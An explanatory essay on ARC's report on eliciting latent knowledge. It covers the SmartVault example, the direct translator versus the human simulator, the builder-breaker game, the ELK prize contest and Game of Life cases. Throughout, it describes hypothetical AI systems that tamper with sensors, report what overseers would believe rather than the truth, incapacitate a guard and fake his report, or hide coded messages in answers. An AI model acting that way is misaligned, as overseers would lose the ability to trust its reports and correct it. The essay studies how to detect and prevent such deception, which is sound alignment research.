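# How ARC's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge treats what a model "knows"

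## The SmartVault and two ways its AI could answer questions

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to report facts that it uses in its predictions but does not show in its outputs. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, December 2021) set out the problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to make powerful AI systems act as their developers intend. The report considers a model that forecasts what a camera will record and that people use to choose actions. If an action would make the camera record something false, people see only the false picture, even though the model's forecast depended on the deception. ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano, Cotra and Xu work from a case in which they think nobody would dispute what the model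 knows, instead of defining "knowledge".

### How a plan that fools the camera can win

The report's example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond from thieves. It has many sensors and actuators (parts that move or switch something), and the right combination of these can stop even a sophisticated robbery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the actuators, so builds an AI to do it.

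The main part of this AI is the predictor, a trained model that takes in what the camera has shown so far and a sequence of actions the vault might carry out, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People watch these predicted videos and judge how good the outcome looks, and the developers train a second model to predict those judgements. A search then tries possible action sequences, scores the predicted video for each, and picks the sequence with the best score. The search could be simple brute force, and the authors think a cleverer one would not change the argument.

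A few action sequences are simple enough for people to follow, but many are far too complicated, so people judge the videos instead. They can look at the end of a video and see whether the diamond is there.

The weakness is that the score depends only on the predicted video. For example, one plan might trap the robber and leave the diamond on its pedestal, while another lets the robber take the diamond and shows the camera a picture of it. The two predicted videos can be identical, in which case both plans get the same score. If stopping robbers is hard and tampering with the camera is easy, the search will tend to find plans that tamper with the camera. This can happen without anyone designing the system to cheat, as long as such plans are among the candidates.

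One remedy is to add more cameras, perhaps watching one another. Christiano and colleagues favour extra sensors but do not rely on them, because a capable enough system might find plans that defeat every sensor at once. An owner who must keep adding cameras to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is also in a bad position. A human guard who walks in to check is just one more sensor. In the worst case they consider, the SmartVault incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report itself.

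ARC would rather ask the model. If the owner could ask whether the video shows what is really happening in the room and rely on the answer being true, a "no" would be reason enough to reject the plan, even if the owner didn't understand how the trick worked.

### From a good prediction to knowledge

Asking the model questions helps only if it has the information we want. ARC argues that it does, because the predictor correctly forecasts what the camera will show after a complicated sequence of actions, including after the camera has stopped showing the room. The predictor could not have forecast that part correctly if it did not "know" about the tampering. The quotation marks around "know" are in the report.

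Two plans can involve the same robber and the same theft but differ in what the camera shows. Plan A's actions corrupt the camera, which keeps showing a diamond, while plan B's leave it alone, so it shows an empty pedestal. A predictor that gets both videos right gives different outputs for A and B, so something in its computation must differ between them. If it stays accurate over many such pairs, that difference must correlate with tampering or with something that closely accompanies tampering. Accuracy alone therefore implies that this information is somewhere in the predictor's computation, which is a nontrivial result.

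A predictor could forecast A and B perfectly using a rule like "after actions like these, the picture stays as it was", without its computation containing anything like the thought "the camera no longer shows the room". Whether having that rule counts as knowing about tampering depends on what "know" means, and the predictor's accuracy can't settle that. In *ELK Thought Dump*, Demski (2022) points out that all we know about the predictor is that it predicts its observations well. Demski accepts predictive accuracy as a way of training a model but considers it inadequate as a theory of truth, because it leaves no room for truths about people or objects outside the observations.

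Once the camera is stuck on a false picture, the picture is the same whether the diamond is on the pedestal or in the robber's bag, so a predictor can forecast those frames without working out where the diamond went. The inference therefore supports "the model knows the video is false" better than "the model knows the diamond is gone", though "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses both as examples of what one might ask. The second claim has more support in another of the report's cases, where a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and the screen later rips. To forecast the view through the tear, a predictor has to keep track of what is behind the screen.

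Experiments on a much simpler task show that a model can predict accurately without the picture of the world that a person would expect it to have. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted orbits well, even in solar systems outside its training data. They then briefly trained it to output the gravitational force on a planet. Its force predictions were poor, and they implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the slice of data. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports later experiments on synthetic planetary motion, in which the outcome depended on how much of the past orbit the model was given. It learned a Newtonian model with a context of two steps, but fitted ellipses, as Kepler had, with long contexts.

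These results apply only partly to the vault. Ellipses and forces yield the same orbits, so a model can predict orbits equally well without representing forces. Tampering, however, changes the video, so a predictor that ignored it would be wrong. In both cases, though, an accurate model need not represent a fact in the form a person would look for, or in a form it can readily use for a new task such as answering questions.

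### The reporter, and two things it might turn out to be

To explain how a model might answer questions, Christiano and colleagues picture its insides as a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows from each variable to those that depend on it and probabilities that govern each dependence. A small one for the vault might contain "robber enters", "camera tampered with", "diamond in room" and "camera shows a diamond", with arrows into "camera shows a diamond" from both the tampering and the diamond. Inference means using the values of the observed variables to calculate the probabilities of all the others.

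In the report's test case, the predictor reasons with a Bayes net. It fixes the first part of the video and the action sequence, infers everything else, and outputs probabilities for the second part of the video. Its variables may be as high-level as "Is the diamond in the room?" or as low-level as the voltage on a wire. The people who label the training data reason with a different Bayes net.

Under this assumption, it is easy, almost by stipulation, to get from what the model predicts to what it knows. If the predictor forecasts a diamond on screen because a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering must appear somewhere in the probabilities it computed. ARC concedes that any real model will be messier. It defends the simplification because some models might sometimes reason this way, and a training method meant to work whatever the model's internals should not fail in this case.

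The reporter is a part that the developers add to the predictor. It shares the computation that works out what is going on, but it answers questions about the situation instead of outputting a video. The baseline strategy trains it only on easy questions. A weak AI runs the vault, with plans simple enough that people can understand everything from the video and the list of actions. This AI may sometimes tamper with a sensor, but only in extremely obvious ways. People label these cases, and the developers train the reporter to match the labels, hoping that it will keep answering correctly once a stronger AI makes plans that no person can follow. This is plausible because the predictor already has an internal model of the situation, and the most natural way to answer may be to put that model into words.

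A reporter that does this is a direct translator, which converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. Suppose the predictor has a variable recording what is at each point in space, while the owner thinks of the diamond as being "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The translator goes through the points, finds the diamond, and checks which of the owner's descriptions covers that spot.

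Not every conversion will be so simple. Christiano and colleagues admit that they don't know how to specify the conversions precisely in general, "or even why we should expect them to exist", although they construct a toy world, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the right conversion is clear. According to the forum post *Core assumptions of ELK*, the whole problem mainly assumes that "diamond" is a natural concept for the predictor as well as for people, and useful to both for roughly the same reasons. That assumption could be false. For example, one can track the footballer Lionel Messi with a GPS device, or by reading on the internet about his tournaments and personal life. Both methods give his location, but they use facts that have little in common, and it is not obvious what a dictionary between them would look like.

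Training could also produce a human simulator. This reporter takes only the observed and predicted video and the action sequence from the predictor. It then runs the human's inference on them and answers with what a human would believe after seeing that video and those actions.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on the training data. In one case, a robber walks out with the diamond in full view of the camera. The direct translator reads from the predictor's variables that the diamond is outside the vault, so it answers no to "Is the diamond in the room?" The human simulator works out that anyone watching would believe the diamond was gone, so it also answers no, which matches the label. Their answers match the labels wherever the people labelling the data get the answer right, and the baseline strategy uses only cases where they should. Training reduces the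 loss, which measures how far the answers are from the labels, and the loss is the same for both reporters. The data therefore give no reason to prefer either, and which one training produces depends on its other tendencies, such as favouring simpler functions.

When the tampering is good enough to fool a person, the translator still answers no, but the simulator's answer changes to yes. Questioning the simulator would therefore protect the owner no better than watching the video, since any plan that fools the viewer would also pass the questioning.

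Labelling errors can break the tie in favour of the human simulator. Suppose that in 20 of 10,000 labelled cases, a good replica fooled the labeller, who wrote "yes, the diamond is there". A human simulator reproduces all 20 mistakes and gets a perfect score, while a direct translator gives the true answers and is penalised for each. Only errors with a pattern have this effect, because the simulator can predict random slips no better than the translator can. Christiano and colleagues nevertheless set errors aside, because perfect labels would still leave the tie and because they see several ways to reduce errors, such as penalising only answers that a person is confident are wrong, or training an AI critic to point out how the labeller might have slipped.

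Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved a formal version of both points in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). In their model, an evaluator rewards answers that match its best guess, and an "evaluation simulator" is an agent that answers with those guesses. They call an agent robustly capable if its behaviour is optimal under every shift in circumstances. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that doesn't favour some robustly capable agents over others may still produce an evaluation simulator.

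The theorem assumes this indifference, so it does not apply to strategies that favour honest agents for some reason other than their behaviour in training. ARC looks for a solution among those strategies later in the 2021 report. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers share a single set of variables, so nothing needs to be translated. The human simulator is therefore a threat even when the AI and its developers have the same concepts. If their variables differ, finding the ones that represent the diamond is an additional difficulty.

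### Action X in numbers

An appendix to the ELK report puts figures on the difference between the reporters. A robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops them. Over some range of inputs, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2% of the time. (The authors grant that 1% is far too high for tampering by random actions.)

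Some action sequences have an innocuous-looking property, X. It might be repeated access to one location in memory, which can corrupt neighbouring locations and become a first step towards corrupting the camera. The predictor has learned this mechanism, so it assigns tampering a 49% probability given X. A person can notice X but does not see its significance, so their estimate stays at 1%. Both assign a 1% probability to the vault really stopping the robber. Given X, the total probability that the diamond will look safe is therefore about 50% according to the predictor and about 2% according to the person.

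The direct translator reports the predictor's probabilities, which are 49% for tampering and 1% for a real defence. If the two events are independent, the chance of both is 0.49 × 0.01, or about 0.5%.

The human simulator draws on two models that disagree. It takes the video from the predictor, so after X it is looking at a safe diamond about half the time. It then explains that video as the person would. To someone who thinks tampering and real defence equally likely beforehand, at 1% each, a safe-looking diamond is as good a sign of tampering as of defence, and each gets about 50%. When the video shows a theft, neither has happened. Hence:

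- tampering: 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25
- real defence: 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25

These figures match neither the predictor's probabilities nor those the person would assign before seeing a video. They also badly overstate the chance of a successful defence, putting it at 25 times the predictor's estimate, and an error in that direction is the kind that matters to the owner.

The simulator's figure for both events together needs a correction. Christiano and colleagues give it as 0.5%, and contrast it with the 6% that independence would give (0.25 × 0.25). In the person's model, the chance of both events is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the chance that the diamond looks safe is 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.0001 = 0.0199. Dividing the first by the second gives about 0.5%, which seems to be the printed figure. But this is the chance of both events *given that the diamond looks safe*, and the two 25% figures don't have that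 condition. Multiplying it by the 50% chance that the diamond looks safe gives a comparable figure of about 0.25%. The error doesn't weaken the argument, because the corrected figure is about 25 times lower than independence would give, rather than about 12 times lower.

| Probability given X | Direct translator | Person, before any video | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 1% | about 25% |
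| Vault stops the robber | 1% | 1% | about 25% |
| Both | about 0.5% | 0.01% | about 0.25% |
| Diamond looks safe | about 50% | about 2% | about 50% |

The shortfall could reveal a human simulator. In its answers, tampering and safety are almost mutually exclusive, because a person who has one explanation for the video no longer needs the other. Developers could penalise a reporter for such correlations. The test works even if the two events are not independent in reality, for example because the vault has the resources for only one of them. The simulator will still show a stronger negative correlation than the translator whenever the predictor assigns a higher probability than the person does to the diamond looking safe.

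"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" then describes a reporter that would pass the test without translating anything. It starts from the simulator's answers, searches for properties whose correlation would look suspicious, and changes its answers until the correlation disappears. It would even appear more consistent than the direct translator. ARC writes that it has very little idea whether this rules out consistency checks.

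## The builder-breaker game and what counts as a clear failure

The argument that the baseline strategy could produce a human simulator was one round of a game. Christiano and colleagues describe their research as play between a builder, who proposes ways to train a reporter, and a breaker, who describes how each might fail. A round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy, such as training the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence.
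2. The breaker proposes a test case in which the strategy might fail, such as one where the predictor and the people reason with different Bayes nets.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce in that case (the direct translator).
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead (the human simulator).
5. The builder can argue that the scenario is implausible, by asking for more detail until an inconsistency appears, or by showing that the strategy would produce the right reporter after all.

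If the builder wins the argument, the breaker has to find a new counterexample. If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new strategy, although the builder often gets to revise the description of the desired reporter first. ARC hopes to end up with a strategy that nobody can break on paper and that is ready for experiments. Failing that, it hopes to find a test case that defeats every strategy its researchers can think of and undermines the intuition that ELK ought to be possible.

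Most moves are informal. The breaker first tries to defeat a whole family of strategies at once, and the builder fills in details only if that proves difficult. Mathematicians similarly leave proofs informal when they expect they could formalise them. If the players can't make a vague counterexample precise on demand, they take that as a sign that they have trusted their intuitions too far.

A strategy is ruled out if it fails in any logically and physically possible case, however unlikely. Under this worst-case standard, a strategy has to work however training shapes the model's reasoning. Christiano and colleagues adopt the standard mainly because they fear that a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon after AI passes that level, before anyone has time to develop another. For example, a method that depends on AI being unable to outsmart people may stop working very quickly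 once AI becomes superhuman in key areas, perhaps with little warning.

A strategy must also be competitive, meaning it may use only a little more computation than training the same model without an honest reporter. Otherwise developers would have an economic reason to leave the reporter out.

### Judging without a definition

The formal problem statement starts from an ordinary model. The builder must supply a version that does the original task about as well, runs in about the same time, and also answers questions. The new version succeeds if it never gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another answer. This criterion depends on what "knows" means, but Christiano and colleagues write, "We don't pretend to have a formal definition". They don't expect to have one until someone solves the problem, and until then "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment".

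ARC defends its informal use of "know" by arguing that every approach so far fails in cases where nobody would dispute the word, and that finding a strategy whose failures are debatable would already be significant progress. In the forum discussion of the report, ARC added that its informal definitions are better suited to judging counterexamples than to serving as formal definitions. It conceded that precise definitions might help solve the problem, though they aren't needed to show that current solutions fail. This is plausible, because a breaker can point to a wrong answer without a theory of knowledge, but a builder has to find a way for training to reward reporting what the model knows rather than merely sounding right.

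To win a round, the breaker has to show three things. First, the model must understand the question, which it does if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question that clarifies the terms. Second, its answer must be unambiguously wrong, which usually means the question is about something concrete and the situation is a central example of its kind. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake and running away with it is a central example of undetectable robbery, but replacing its atoms one at a time over many years is not. Third, the model must know that its answer is wrong. The best evidence is that the model correctly predicts an event's observable consequences while answering that the event did not occur.

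### Seven criteria and a swapped diamond

An appendix expands these conditions into seven informal criteria. To apply them, suppose a mechanism in the pedestal drops the diamond out of the vault and lifts a glass copy into its place. The predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show what looks like a diamond. The owner asks whether the diamond is in the room, and the reporter says yes.

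1. The question is plainly about something in the world, in this case the diamond's location. It must also have meant that in the training examples, and not "Does the picture show a diamond?"
2. The right and wrong answers are very different, as "no" and "yes" are. If the question were about a quantity, the gap would have to be large compared with the uncertainty about it and any vagueness in its definition.
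3. The fact has observable effects that people roughly understand. They know that a diamond on the pedestal shows up on camera and that a missing one normally leaves the pedestal empty. They need not know about everything else that affects the picture, such as the mechanism.
4. The model understands how people use the words. It can predict that anyone who heard about the mechanism would say the diamond was gone, and it answers correctly when a robber carries the diamond off in plain view.
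5. The fact matters to the model's loss. The best forecast of the video often depends on where the diamond is, and a predictor that got this wrong would sometimes forecast a diamond when the camera showed an empty pedestal.
6. Something in the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and the model achieves a lower loss because of it. A variable that follows the diamond's position would qualify if the forecasts are good because it does so.
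7. The same is true on this particular occasion. The forecast scores much better in the real world, where the diamond is gone, than it would have scored if the diamond had still been there, and the same variable is responsible.

The last three criteria concern how the model's computation achieves low loss, and they are the closest the report comes to a theory of knowledge. Roughly, a model knows that the diamond is gone if something inside it tracks the diamond and this tracking is why it predicts well. A variable that happened to match the diamond's position but wasn't used in the forecast would not count. Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't define these criteria precisely or test them in an arbitrary situation. They seldom have to in the game, because the breaker decides what is inside the predictor.

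The seventh criterion is hard to apply even to the swapped diamond. If the copy is perfect, the camera shows the same picture whether or not the real diamond is gone. The forecast would have scored just as well if the mechanism had jammed and left the diamond in place, so the criterion is not met. It is met if the copy reflects light a little differently, too faintly for a person to notice, and the predictor gets those pixels right. It is also met if the counterfactual is instead that the copy came up while the diamond stayed in place, because the camera would then have shown two stones. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* refers only to "some kind of counterfactual", which leaves the choice open. A predictor that followed the whole swap would surely know about it even if the copy were perfect, so this criterion is better treated as evidence of knowledge than as a requirement.

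The appendix says that the criteria are not necessary for knowledge, but it then describes a hypothetical model that meets all of them and still, intuitively, didn't know that the other answer was better. Such a case would show that the criteria are not *sufficient*, and a forum commenter pointed out that the sentence should have used that word. The perfect copy suggests that they are not necessary either. If a breaker did produce a case like the one in the appendix, the builder would argue that the model didn't really know, and people would have to judge.

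### Two attempts at better data

Since a human simulator matches the baseline strategy's labels perfectly, the builder next proposes getting labels from someone who knows more than the viewer. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people watching, and then labels what really happened.

Suppose a person could think of 100 software vulnerabilities in the camera. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. An observer looking at the same actions thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates this observer will disagree with the operator's label, so the direct translator now has an advantage.

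The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a better observer. It does the best inference it can in the human Bayes net, which here means checking the actions against all 100 vulnerabilities. Perfect inference would be intractable, since an operator could, for example, encrypt some text that an identical observer would take exponentially long to recover. But the reporter only has to do inference as well as the predictor. If the predictor foresees that the hacked camera will show a normal picture, it must have identified the vulnerability, and the reporter can identify it too. If the predictor misses the vulnerability, the direct translator also gets the question wrong, so the translator no longer has an advantage on the training data.

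This reporter fails when a superhuman AI finds an attack that corrupts the computer's memory, under conditions that look innocuous, through transistor physics that people don't understand. The human Bayes net doesn't include this physics, so searching it more carefully doesn't help, and the reporter says that all is well. The predictor clearly knows otherwise, because its forecast of a false picture depends on the transistor effect.

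A human operator could only have hit on these actions by chance, and would be as surprised by them as any observer. So we can't assume that a reporter that has learned to answer as the operator would know the plan behind them. Christiano and colleagues note that the most likely explanation of such actions might be worse, for example that someone has assassinated the operator and a more intelligent AI is now making the decisions.

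If people don't understand transistors well enough, the builder can try to teach them. The authors use "doing science" to mean anything that extends a person's understanding of the world, from reading books to running experiments, and the builder proposes AI assistants to speed it up. Several schemes for training such assistants safely, including debate and iterated amplification, repeatedly break a task into smaller ones until people can check the smallest directly. These schemes may not work, but the breaker assumes that they do and that the assistants describe their results honestly. An operator with the new knowledge can carry out the transistor attack and label it correctly, which defeats the previous bad reporter.

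The breaker's next objection is about computation. The predictor learned its Bayes net by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters in whatever direction reduces the loss, while people extend theirs through changes they understand. There is no particular reason to expect both processes to acquire the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues compare a more powerful version of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can explain *why* a protein folds in a particular way. The second could easily take much more computation to train.

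Because a strategy must be competitive, the assistants may run out of computation before they can teach people everything the predictor has learned. The bad reporter then does its best inference in the best human-understandable Bayes net they could reach with that computation, and it misses tampering that exploits facts outside that net. The predictor does know about the tampering, as in the transistor attack, because it used the missing facts to predict the false picture. People could probably learn those facts eventually, but not with the computation allowed.

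This counterexample assumes that gradient descent can learn some things more efficiently than people doing science, which nobody has established. The authors call the assumption plausible, but say the builder could overcome it by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. Without such an argument, the breaker can answer "no" whenever the builder asks whether people could learn a given fact by a given method.

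The builder also proposes getting better data by letting people adopt whatever changes to their Bayes net give the best predictions. The breaker answers that the best net may not represent "diamond" or "robber" at all, in which case people could use it to label only the observations themselves.

### A reporter that stops early

When two reporters fit the data equally well, a penalty on some other property, such as complexity, can break the tie. A complexity penalty could favor the direct translator, which only needs to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor, over the human simulator, which has to contain an entire human model. The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. Translation can then keep getting more complicated, with no obvious limit, while the human model stays the same size.

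Another penalty relies on the order in which the predictor computes its variables. The predicted video comes last, and a human simulator needs it to determine what the human will see. A direct translator can read earlier variables, such as the diamond's location. The builder therefore penalizes each reporter for all the computation used to produce the variables it reads. The penalty must also include the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could read only the inputs and redo the predictor's work itself.

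In the case of the fake screen that later rips, a direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has worked out that the robber takes the diamond. A human simulator has to wait until the end of the video to see whether anything reveals the theft, which takes more computation.

The breaker's new reporter avoids the wait by stopping as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will still be there or that a person watching will think so. Suppose a very competent robber first rigs the camera to keep showing a safe diamond, and will carry out the theft only if nobody can detect it. At the moment of tampering, the predictor may not yet have worked out whether the theft will happen, but the reporter can already establish that no human will believe the diamond was stolen, so it stops and says the diamond is safe. If this shortcut ever helps on the training data, training can produce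 a reporter that uses it.

The predictor already has the tampering among its variables when the reporter answers. It then infers the theft too, because in the test case it infers every variable in its Bayes net, but the reporter never uses that result. So the model knows about both, though its knowledge of the theft depends on how the breaker has set up the predictor. Once the robber has permanently rigged the camera, the video will be the same with or without a theft, and a different predictor could forecast it without inferring whether a theft occurred. With that predictor, the failure would be clear only for a question about the camera.

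### The game in public

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center let anyone play the builder for prize money. According to its *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry could win without solving ELK if it survived all the existing counterexamples, so that the breaker would need to add something new to the test case. Any such entry would earn $5,000, and a sufficiently promising idea that the organisers had not considered could earn $50,000. The center also told entrants that the breaker would probably respond to a training strategy by imagining a model that chooses its answers to minimise exactly the loss it was trained on.

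The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the first round brought 30 proposals from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000. The center's *ELK prize results* gives a final total of 197 proposals. The organisers awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Nobody received the $50,000 prize, and most entries explored approaches that the organisers had already considered.

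One winning proposal, by Sam Marks, starts from a robber who puts up a fake screen in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two camera frames and leaves no trace on the video. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, so a direct translator answers almost identically, but a human simulator switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is there". Training could penalise such jumps by comparing answers when the predictor's internal states are close together. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the stored text but reverses its meaning, so the direct translator's answers jump as well.

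Many other entrants proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers help a second AI, for example to guess the predictor's internal state. True answers should help, but so could a coded message hidden in the reporter's phrasing, or in made-up answers to questions that people can't check. Entrants tried to prevent this by restricting the wording and requiring the answers to be consistent. The Alignment Research Center then imagined a reporter that describes a consistent but invented world and encodes its message in details that can't be determined from the video. Those details could include whether anyone has tampered with the camera, which is what the owner wants to know.

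Neither dispute required deciding what the predictor knew, since both were about which reporter the training process would favour. The judges found it harder to decide when a counterexample was new. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged that it had made many fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest.

### Worst cases and probabilities

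One entrant, who later reviewed the report, found it strange that a single counterexample could eliminate a proposal. The reviewer would have preferred to rank proposals by how likely they were to reduce the chance of misalignment, and wanted to know what ARC would do if it still had no worst-case solution when human-level AI was two years away.

Besides the danger of a sudden breakdown, Christiano and colleagues gave practical reasons for their standard. Researchers can test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one. They can also work with simple cases and study failures that existing models are too weak to show. If any strategy meets the standard, aiming for it also greatly narrows the search. Christiano put the chance that worst-case ELK is solvable at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

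These are good reasons for a research method, but they don't help a developer choose among imperfect strategies. ARC largely accepted this in the forum discussion. It said its method was not well suited to most questions about how much the builder's ideas would help in practice, and that without the worst-case standard it would turn to messier reasoning and more experiments. It still saw a use for strategies the breaker had defeated. Training a reporter may take little compute compared with training the predictor, so developers could train many reporters by different methods and check whether any of them reports tampering.

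Ranking strategies by how likely they are to work would also make it harder to manage without a definition of knowledge. The breaker needs only one clear case to eliminate a strategy, and can make the case clear by specifying how the predictor works. But anyone estimating how often the strategy would fail in practice would have to judge what real models know without being able to specify what is inside them.

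## Clear cases and border cases: gliders, a swapped chair and miasma

Christiano and colleagues specify the inside of a predictor most fully in an appendix on Conway's Game of Life. The game is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes in steps. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The appendix treats these rules as the physics of a world whose people can't see individual cells, only how many are alive in each 1,000 by 1,000 block.

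### Two ways to find a glider

The predictor has learned the rules. It starts with a probability for every history of the grid that obeys them. It discards the histories that conflict with the counts so far and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. It then uses these probabilities to forecast later counts.

People in this world think about objects instead. They know of a four-cell "A" that stays still, a three-cell "B" that moves back and forth, and a five-cell "D" that moves diagonally. Their D is a glider, a pattern of live cells that reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. If a D is at (4, 10) at step 30, they can say that it will be at (5, 11) at step 34. They infer that a D is passing when a difference of five moves across the counts. They also know rough statistics, such as that a churning "Active" region emits a D on 2% of steps.

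Suppose someone asks how likely it is that a D will be at (5, 11) at step 34. The direct translator looks up the cell pattern for a D, checks each of the predictor's remaining histories for that pattern at that place and step, and adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain it. If they total 0.9, it answers 90%. The human simulator takes each history, works out the counts that people would observe, and calculates how likely they would then think it that a D was at (5, 11). Its answer is the average of those figures, weighted by the predictor's probabilities. (The printed code starts the human inference from the predictor's prior, but the surrounding text makes clear that it should be the human one.)

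The appendix doesn't describe a deception, but one is easy to add. A large machine made of cells, of a kind people have never encountered, might change the counts just as a passing D would. The direct translator would find no glider and answer close to 0%, while the human simulator would answer close to 100%. The direct translator would clearly be right, since this world contains only cells and a D is a particular pattern of them.

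The translator, though correct, can still be more complex than the simulator. It has to store the cell pattern of every object, so its complexity grows in proportion to the number of cells in those patterns. Christiano and colleagues argue that the simulator's complexity grows more slowly, because it stores how the objects behave. Writing down a moving pattern of a million cells could take a million entries, but "moves straight ahead at speed 2" is the same length for a pattern of any size. Checking for a pattern also takes time proportional to its size, while human inference slows down less, assuming that people whose objects are larger make coarser observations. For large enough objects, penalties on complexity and on computation could therefore both favour the simulator. Some huge patterns are repetitive and have short descriptions, so the translator won't always lose, but the breaker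 needs only one world in which it does.

The example also counts against the builder's penalty on reporters that work with many different predictors. The penalty is meant to catch human simulators. A human simulator uses only the counts, so it would work with almost any predictor that represents them in the same way, while the translator's dictionary would produce gibberish if someone rearranged the predictor's other variables. A bad reporter can avoid the penalty by memorising one predictor and giving nonsense answers with any other. Memorising a predictor ought to take a lot of information, but the physics of this one fits into three short rules. Christiano and colleagues don't consider the matter completely settled, because a predictor also needs a prior over starting conditions, which would have to be complicated in a world with people in it.

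### The missing dictionary

The direct translator works in the Game of Life because the example's designers could write a dictionary from objects to cells. Christiano and colleagues admit in a footnote that they can't do this in general, but they offer an intuition about why such a dictionary might exist. The predictor and the person each have a model that forecasts well because it corresponds in some way to reality. A translation would then go from the predictor's variables to reality, and from there to the person's variables. They think a better philosophical account of this correspondence might lead to a solution to ELK, though it may not be necessary.

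In the Game of Life, both steps are trivial because the predictor's variables are the cells themselves and the appendix equates each familiar object with a pattern of cells. Neither correspondence is guaranteed for a predictor trained on real video. It might forecast well by tracking parts of reality that correspond to nothing in the person's model, and then the two steps wouldn't connect its variables to the person's concepts.

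Even in the toy dictionary, "Active" and "Stable" don't correspond to any single cell pattern. They are catch-all labels for counts that people find confusing. Yet one of the sample questions is whether cell (50, 23) is Active at step 58, and the given answer is no. A translator would need a rule for which patterns count as Active, and that rule depends partly on what confuses people.

The Alignment Research Center later returned to gliders with a different approach, searching for the "reason" behind particular correlations in a model's output. The Center hopes that this will reveal structure inside the model.

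### A chair, a random number and a strawberry

For now, ARC's report covers only narrow elicitation. The reporter has to answer correctly only when people already understand the question and the answer would be unambiguous to anyone who knew what was going on. It doesn't have to settle what words mean or teach people new concepts. Christiano and colleagues also discuss several border cases, and in most of them they replace the question of what a thing is with the question of why it looks the way it does.

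Suppose a predicted video shows people leading healthy lives. The ordinary explanation is that the AI met their needs, they went on living, and working cameras recorded it. The video could look the same if the camera faced a moving picture, if the people were actors or automata, or if tiny computers controlled some of their neurons. In those cases, the video looks normal only because someone made an extra effort to make it look that way. The reporter has to distinguish the ordinary explanation from all the others. It doesn't have to describe what happened instead, and ARC would accept "it just happened by chance".

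In a simpler example, an AI might describe the world as constantly changing fields, with no lasting objects. If someone asks whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago, the AI should still say yes, because "it's the same chair" is how people explain why the chair at 7:06 looks like the chair at 7:05. If someone secretly swapped the chair at 7:05 for an identical one, it would be plainly wrong to answer that it is the same chair and nothing has happened to it, since the new chair looks the same because someone chose it to match.

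That answer would be just as wrong if someone replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time during the minute, although people could then argue about whether it was still the "same" chair. Christiano and colleagues take a similar view of the ship of Theseus, the old puzzle about a ship whose planks are all replaced over the years. They don't much care whether it is the same ship, provided the reporter doesn't confuse the reason it looks the same, which is that shipwrights choose similar parts, with another explanation.

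The report's example about neurons depends on how much people's own explanations contain. Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain nudged a neuron. The reporter may attribute the answer to randomness, because people have no further explanation for such a choice and know as little about the chemistry of neurons as about that of the machines. Then Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob says Paris. People would explain this by saying that he knows the answer and is inclined to give it honestly. If someone has replaced that part of his brain with a machine that works out the answer, it would be wrong to say that he answered "because he learned it in school".

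An AI that makes a strawberry from scratch raises the question of which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry. ARC doesn't require an answer and would instead have people trace the strawberry's history. An ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from the seed of an earlier plant, and so on back to one that existed before the AI did anything unusual. A newly assembled strawberry has no such history, so the reporter could say only that atoms came together by chance or that something beyond human understanding happened.

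This test detects unusual cases, which may be harmless. A manufactured strawberry could be good to eat, and a patient whose memory implant supplies the word "Paris" would fail the test in the same way as Bob. These false alarms are tolerable if people treat a failed test as a reason to look further. But asking why something looks normal also replaces one translation problem with another, because the reporter now has to find the ordinary explanation among the predictor's variables.

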